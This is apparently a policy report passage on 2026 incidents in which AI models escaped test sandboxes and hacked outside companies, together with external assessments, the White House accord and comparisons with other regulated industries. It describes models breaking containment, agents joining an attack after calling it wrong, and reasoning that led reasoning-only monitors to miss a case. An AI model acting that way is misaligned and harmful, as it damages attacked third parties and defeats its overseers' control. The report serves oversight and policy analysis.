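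Later models take harmful actions less often, but they still need containment. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic also checked its monitors against the first three incidents, and its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI could face the same problem, since reading models' reasoning is central to its fixes. Its monitors also examine actions, which should make them harder to mislead.

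### Google, Meta and the outside testers

In a similar case in May, Google's Gemini got onto the internet during a test by Irregular and guessed passwords for three websites that it treated as part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after a press report. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

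Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. A testing partner's error had given the model unintended internet access, as CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports. A day earlier, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had also seen models go beyond the intended limits of a test.

Specialist firms can offer developers more varied tests and an independent view. But when several developers use the same firm, a weakness in its methods can affect all of them. A developer also can't assume that the firm has isolated a test properly just because the contract requires it.

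### Careless engineering or a loss of control?

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the alarm over Hugging Face was misplaced. He argues that ExploitGym asks AI systems to break into things and that language models often come up with odd plans, so it is unsurprising that one plan involved getting around restrictions. He blames OpenAI's "sloppiness" and cites Financial Times reporting that the company had received warnings of a possible hacking incident while racing to catch up with Anthropic.

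*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, a TIME article (Booth, 2026), reports that observers call the attack the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asks what to expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain this one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thinks society should prepare for a time when even the best containment practices aren't good enough.

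There is plenty of evidence of carelessness. At Anthropic, Google and Meta, someone had left the internet connected, so the models didn't have to break through the isolation. OpenAI's models did break through, but staff had several chances to stop them. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told TIME that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's had never been fully sealed. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, says the test was completely normal but that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the outside world.

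But carelessness explains how the models got out much better than it explains what they did next. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without OpenAI asking them to, and some wrote that the attack was wrong before joining it. Newport is right that no malice was necessary, but a system that understands a limit and ignores it is harder to contain than one that only produces strange plans. He also wrote before the August reports, which contain most of the evidence on this point.

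The claim that this incident was the first is also doubtful. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January and Google's in May, though neither was public in July. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

Carelessness is only part of the problem, but fairly ordinary rules could do much to reduce it. Regulators could require isolation checks, live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop a run, and they could inspect contractors as well as developers. These measures would probably have prevented the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

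If models can defeat even well-built isolation, a developer needs evidence about how a model behaves before putting it through the riskiest tests. The developer might start with weaker versions or shorter runs, and postpone any test it couldn't contain. But this approach would delay the measurements that show how dangerous the model is. It would also be hard to write into law, because nobody has a reliable test of how a model will behave when there appears to be no monitoring.

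The evidence supports starting with the ordinary rules, which take little effort to follow and address failures that have already happened several times. They aren't enough for models as capable as OpenAI's prototype, which got out of a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

### What did the rules require before July, and what has changed?

Before July 2026, the main safety frameworks focused more on preventing theft of a model's weights than on containing the model during testing. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development only if a model reached the Critical level. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached that level in cybersecurity.

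In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It now says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

California's SB 53 sets no technical standard for a test environment, and none of the main AI laws has graded containment requirements like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally.

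The clearest changes since then have come from the companies. OpenAI shut down the research prototype, locked away its weights and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic briefly paused its own cyber tests, paused those run by outside partners for longer, and then resumed both under its new practices.

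| | OpenAI's new rules for its research | Anthropic's new practices for itself and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None for high-risk work, except through a controlled service where a task needs it | None by default; exceptions depend on whether testers can reliably halt a run that exceeds its scope |
| Checks on isolation | Regular automated attacks using OpenAI's own models | A check before every evaluation, plus supervised escape attempts |
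| Monitoring | Reasoning and actions, whenever a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above uses tools in training or tests | Reasoning, actions and network traffic during cyber tests |
| Stopping a run | Staff should pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | The monitor ends the run and alerts a person |

Anthropic's approach is faster than OpenAI's because, in Anthropic's internal tests, a classifier blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and then gives them up to 30 more to decide, so a run could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. OpenAI's rule lets people dismiss a false alarm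 without interrupting a long test, but it depends on the kind of human judgement that failed in June. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This may be the most useful change, given how many warnings its staff had already seen. The company also plans to reward models in training for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, which would address one cause of the attack. As with the technical measures, OpenAI set these commitments itself and can revise them.

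Governments have moved more slowly. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, in addition to California's investigation. Most of the changes that California recommended in November still need legislation.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. It would also require them to report certain incidents, including a loss of control. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that this duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-ins at Hugging Face and the other companies all happened during structured testing, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report them.

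## Who outside the company checks the tests?

Developers don't always have to report a test that goes wrong, and they are often the only people who have seen the full results when a test goes well. Government testers examine some models before release, and a small group of nonprofits and specialist firms does most of the other outside checks. Developers choose whether to invite these organizations and can stop inviting them. How much the organizations can find depends largely on what the developer lets them see.

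### What a few days with a model can show

Assessors usually test a nearly finished model through a programming interface, much as a customer would use it. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside assessors tested the model's ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack. Some assessors also get earlier versions. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, it compared the model with pre-release snapshots, which can show whether such behavior is getting stronger.

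This level of access works well for questions about the model itself, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such access misses the harm a misaligned model could do inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. And a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well.

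The attack on Hugging Face involved the first two problems, because it came mostly from an internal prototype, and staff had let a suspicious run continue. An assessor who spent a few days with the release version of GPT-5.6 Sol could not have discovered either fact.

### What records and raw reasoning add

Some assessors also get access to a company's records. In 2025, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage, the company gave it unredacted internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, so it could include models with no release date.

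An assessor who has the records can compare a company's argument with the evidence behind it. METR did this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which led to the unfavourable verdict on Anthropic's February report. A model's raw reasoning can also show that it suspects it is being tested, though Apollo Research thinks assessors need to examine models' inner workings as well.

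The weakness is that the company selects the records. An assessor can't ask for a document that nobody has mentioned, and what an interview reveals depends on the employee's candour. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR ran the first at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. These were in the companies' monitoring, so testing a model through an interface could not have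 revealed them.

These trials were small, and so was METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the investigators could not question the model involved. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a continuing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun work. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its assessments of the company's models, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto these assessments but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під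 капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

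OpenAI announced its programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Between them, they will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

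| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, continuing | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
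| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Within agreed limits | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | METR's own reports, with no veto | Public reports, including the limits of the work | A report that excludes results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

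Apollo's task at OpenAI is broader than Transluce's. It will look at whether training rewards models for undermining their controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will mainly check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It will see raw reasoning, many transcripts from past runs and documents supporting OpenAI's safety case, and can use some of its own tools.

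Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

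The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it discovered that the model was prone to breaking out of its sandbox, as OpenAI's prototype did in July, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the board committee responsible for safety, but not the public or another company the model might attack. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's leaders couldn't claim they hadn't been told.

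### What would a good arrangement look like?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, identifies seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. It focuses on the risks of internal use, which are the hardest to examine from outside.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models |
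| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long should the assessment last? | Indefinitely, or for a flexible period if that isn't yet feasible |
| When should it take place? | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance |
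| What should the public learn? | The findings, evidence and limitations, in a detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about a serious concern? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body |

A developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluators its reasons. It should also publish a response to each report, stating which recommendations it will adopt and how. These responses would help outsiders see whether an assessment had changed anything. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

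Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to these recommendations than OpenAI's pilots are, because it has no end date and gives METR nearly as much access as an employee has. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee. Transluce can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

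Continuous assessment matters because developers now release models every few weeks. A team that stays for six weeks will see only one or two models and the monitoring in place at the time. If it finds a flaw, it may leave before anyone can show that the fix works. Assessors who remain longer also learn which employees to ask about a problem and which records to request, so they should be able to investigate the next incident faster.

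### Can a company keep its secrets and still be open to scrutiny?

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything itself. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. The security concern is genuine, since a full description of a hole in a company's monitoring could help someone exploit it. Evaluators can also be targets. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed its public systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

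But these risks are a better reason to control how evaluators work than to keep them out. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can protect its secrets better in its own offices than when it shares them remotely. It can supervise visitors, keep them away from unrelated work, restrict what they take home and require a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. These precautions matter especially for METR, because it is now an embedded assessor at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

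Redaction is harder to resolve. The public version of METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research included the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since Anthropic worries about faster progress by competitors, but the redactions also protect its business.

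For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. As Brinsa notes, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more about the speed-up than "less than two". Readers learned of that difference only because an outsider had seen both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

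The critics' best reply to the argument for secrecy is that a company shouldn't decide alone which facts are too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues would leave editorial control with the evaluators, so a company couldn't remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. Giving the unredacted report to someone outside management would add a further safeguard. Transluce's arrangement does this, but the recipient is still a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

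In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely give software companies this time, which makes sense for a flaw in a monitoring system but less sense for a finding that a model isn't ready for release. If publication is delayed until after the launch, customers will already be using the model when they learn of the problem. A fixed maximum delay that ended by the release would largely solve this.

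### Are the assessors independent?

An assessor who depends on the developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce isn't taking any payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and workspace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably withstand losing access to a developer. A consultancy such as Accenture, by contrast, could lose other work in the industry if its report were unfavourable.

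Evaluators can face social as well as financial pressure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

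METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports, which counts against the charge that it goes easy on the company. METR said that one report didn't support its conclusion, that the private version of another expressed less certainty, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for a government and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it. METR's criticisms have done the company little harm so far, because METR also concluded that the risk from the models in question was low. The arrangement won't really be tested until METR finds something that should delay an important release.

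Developers also choose who assesses them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for turning someone away, but a developer could also use "confidentiality" as a pretext to exclude a known critic. A regulator or an independent body could assign assessors from an approved list instead. The developer could still object to a particular person, but it would have to give that body a reason.

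Even then, there may not be enough people to do the checking. METR is working inside two companies while it reviews risk reports, tests models before release and investigates incidents. When it examined the Hugging Face attack, the investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues expect some assessments to need several organisations, because few have expertise in every area. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

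### What did companies promise the White House?

Demand for assessors is about to grow. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan with four points: internal controls, an internal safety team, outside auditors and a review by the board.

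The companies promised "robust internal controls" and said they would work to prevent their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. The auditors are to assess whether the systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Trump compared the agreement to a constitution, but it had no deadlines and, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026), no penalties.

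On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
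| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check whether it has kept its promises | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it easier to see who has kept the promises, but some of the promises are weak. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, notes that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor.

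The term "auditor" is even vaguer. In company accounting, an auditor has a professional qualification, follows published standards and gives a formal opinion. The accord's publicly reported terms don't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how much access they need, what standard they should apply or whether they must publish anything. The basic task is also unclear, because checking that a model works as its designers intended wouldn't establish whether it could help someone build a weapon.

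A company could therefore meet the deadline with anything from a permanent team like METR's to a short contract with a consultancy that reads a few documents. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, although Transluce, for one, will still be partway through its six weeks on 31 December and isn't taking any money.

Standards that could fill the gap are beginning to appear. Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A company can't satisfy this requirement with a pilot on a subject it chooses. But because the audit measures compliance,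 a developer with an undemanding framework could pass it easily.

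## How do drugs, aircraft, nuclear plants and cars compare?

An audit can only be as strict as the standard behind it, and AI companies still write most of their own standards. Governments set the standards that makers of drugs, aircraft, reactors and cars must meet. But these industries differ from one another more than people suggest when they call for "an FDA for AI". They differ in what a company must show before its product goes into use, what numerical threshold it must meet, who runs the tests, who can refuse approval, and what happens afterwards. The comparison also includes high-containment laboratories, which don't sell a product, because their staff deliberately handle something dangerous, as people do when they test a frontier model with its safeguards off.

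### Drugs

A drug company must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is safe and effective for a stated use. The FDA gets involved years before the company applies to sell the drug, because the tests could hurt people. Before the first human trial, the company must submit its animal data, manufacturing information and study plans. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, a team of specialists has 30 days to review them. The team can order a clinical hold if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the investigators aren't qualified. Holds are rare. If the agency raises no objection within the 30 days, the trial can begin.

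Companies run the trials, which get larger as the evidence builds up:

| | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
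| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Establish the benefit and find less common side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the three rates shows that about 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs get all the way through, so drug companies expect most of their candidates to fail. A frontier AI developer usually responds to a worrying result by adding safeguards or restricting access.

The FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits rather than using a single number for acceptable safety, so it will accept much harsher side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. In its guide, the FDA asks for adequate data from two large, controlled trials before a company applies, although the law also lets the agency rely on one trial with confirming evidence. For a new drug, the FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months if the drug has priority.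 The company can't sell the drug if the FDA refuses.

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean thousands of cases among millions of users. Companies must therefore keep reporting side effects after approval, and some run Phase 4 trials with several thousand more patients. The FDA can add warnings to a drug or withdraw its approval.

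### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets detailed safety standards. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one accepted way of doing this for an airliner's systems. The worse a failure's effects, the rarer the failure must be. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would kill more than one person and usually destroy the aircraft, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. With narrow exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault.

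The figure of one per billion hours comes from a fairly rough calculation. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts with the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, they caused four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step: a large aircraft might have 100 failures that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total rate, or one per billion hours. The 10% and the 100 are convenient assumptions, but they gave every manufacturer the same target.

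No test programme could show directly that an aircraft meets it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long such a test would take. Let μ be the average time to failure, n the number of units on test and r the number of failures the testers wait to see. If the testers replace each unit that fails, the expected length of the test is:

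D = μ × r/n

Suppose the chance of failure must be one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure, μ, is then about 10 billion hours. A single unit would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce one failure, and 10,000 units running together would take 114 years. One failure is also too few for a reliable estimate. The FAA's target is ten times less strict because it applies to each hour of flight, but ten units would still need over 11,000 years to produce one failure at that level.

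Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and predict from the trend how reliable the software will become. For one program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and choose the output by vote. This produces extreme reliability only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can demonstrate at such low failure rates. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only fairly modest claims about reliability.

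Manufacturers therefore calculate the number from the failure probabilities of individual parts. In an example from the FAA, a backup has a one in 1,000 chance of having already failed without anyone noticing, and the main part fails once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives a one in a billion chance per hour of losing both. This is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers must also look for a common cause, such as a fire that could destroy both parts.

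The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex software may be impossible and relies partly on "development assurance". The manufacturer has to show that its engineers wrote complete requirements, checked the design against them and verified the result, with more rigour where a failure would be more harmful. The FAA also warns that calculations alone are generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, so an aircraft's safety depends heavily on the honesty and skill of the people who analyse it.

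### The Boeing 737 MAX

Many of the people who check aircraft designs for the FAA work for the manufacturer. The agency lets some of Boeing's employees act on its behalf, which gives it access to engineers who know the aircraft well. But these employees also depend on Boeing for their careers.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this arrangement failed. The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

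The rule against single faults should have prevented this, but it applies only to failures that the analysis identifies as catastrophic. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety. In 2013, its staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed.

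In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. No rule required Boeing to disclose the result. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

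In an internal survey that year, 39% of responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had faced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Independence was also weak within the FAA, where managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

The MAX also shows the danger of assessing a product by comparing it with its predecessor. Boeing sought an amended certificate for the latest version of a 1967 design, rather than approval for an entirely new aircraft, and the fatal flaw was in one of the changes. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in a similar way. This method saves a lot of repeated work, but the assessor has to find every difference that matters.

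Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reasonably concluded that the rules were inadequate. An AI audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could similarly approve a developer whose framework is inadequate.

Aviation did have a way to learn from the failure. Indonesian and Ethiopian government investigators examined the crashes, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second one, and Congress changed the law. The FAA guidance now implements Congress's instruction that manufacturers clearly document how their systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond.

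### Nuclear plants

Nobody may build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant submits a detailed safety analysis, similar in purpose to what British regulators call a safety case, and NRC staff review it. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public but has never defined the term.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that early regulators had no way to calculate how likely an accident was. They assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and used cautious assumptions to estimate an upper limit on the harm. They also required several layers of protection, including a containment building. The first method for quantifying the safety of the most common type of reactor came in October 1975, more than 20 years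 after the law that created the licensing system.

In 1986, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC adopted goals for how safe a nuclear plant should be. Under these goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. A more practical benchmark for engineers is that severe damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, or less than once a century across a fleet of 100 reactors.

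The NRC uses these numbers to help judge whether its regulations are strict enough, not to grant or refuse a licence. In 1990 it told its staff that the calculations were too uncertain for licensing decisions, so applicants have to comply with the detailed regulations. Another NRC study advises caution about any estimate below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the remaining uncertainties are too great. It also notes that experience had revealed failures that earlier analysts had not fully recognised, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps.

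The NRC wanted the chance of a large release of radioactive material to be below one in a million per reactor-year. Its staff spent several years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the goal far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. AI companies have similar trouble defining phrases such as "significantly help".

Once a nuclear plant is running, the NRC keeps inspectors there and can order it to shut down. The agency can also require improvements, but to go beyond adequate protection, it must show that the changes would make the plant substantially safer and that the added safety justifies the cost. This protects owners from constantly changing rules. A similar test might be too slow for AI, where evaluators may find a new kind of failure every few months.

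### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes standards for matters such as crash protection, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles or issue certificates, but it has tested vehicles for compliance since 1968.

Carmakers have some freedom in how they determine that a vehicle complies with safety standards. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the official test procedures govern the agency's own tests, and that a company needn't design a vehicle so that the agency can run those tests. This matters for unusual designs that the procedures may not have been written for, such as vehicles without conventional driver's controls.

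Most of the government's power over carmakers applies after a car is sold. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and provide a remedy. The agency can also order a recall. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes that the fatality rate has fallen by 80% over six decades, and credits federal standards along with new designs and more automation. Self-certification can evidently work reasonably well, but carmakers certify against standards they didn't write, and they know the government may buy their cars and crash-test them.

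### High-containment laboratories

Before working with a dangerous organism, a laboratory has to decide how to contain it. In the United States, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describes four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled. At that level, the laboratory controls who enters and draws air inward so that it can't drift into the corridor. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus. Staff work in sealed suits supplied with air, or through gloves built into airtight cabinets, and shower before they leave.

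The biosafety level depends on the planned work as well as the organism, since some procedures throw more infectious droplets into the air. For many experiments, a committee at the institution must approve the plan. A laboratory that holds certain especially dangerous germs or toxins must also register with the federal government, undergo inspections and report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors check that the filters, airflow and procedures work as they should, because there is no target for how often germs may escape, such as once in 10,000 years.

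Laboratory work with dangerous organisms is the closest match to testing a dangerous model. Laboratories add protection as an organism becomes more dangerous, but AI companies did nearly the opposite in 2026. OpenAI ran its research prototype without the monitoring it used for most of its employees' coding agents. Laboratories also start with extra precautions when they receive an unknown germ and relax them once they know more. A developer could do the same by assuming that a new model is at least as good at hacking as the best one it has already tested.

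Biosafety levels don't prevent every mistake. In 2014, the CDC may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax after one of its laboratories sent out samples it wrongly thought it had killed. Anthropic and Irregular made a similar mistake when they assumed, without checking properly, that their tests had no internet connection. Unlike anthrax, an AI model might look for a way out, so a containment level for AI would have to take account of a model's behaviour as well as its abilities.

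### Which industry does frontier AI resemble?

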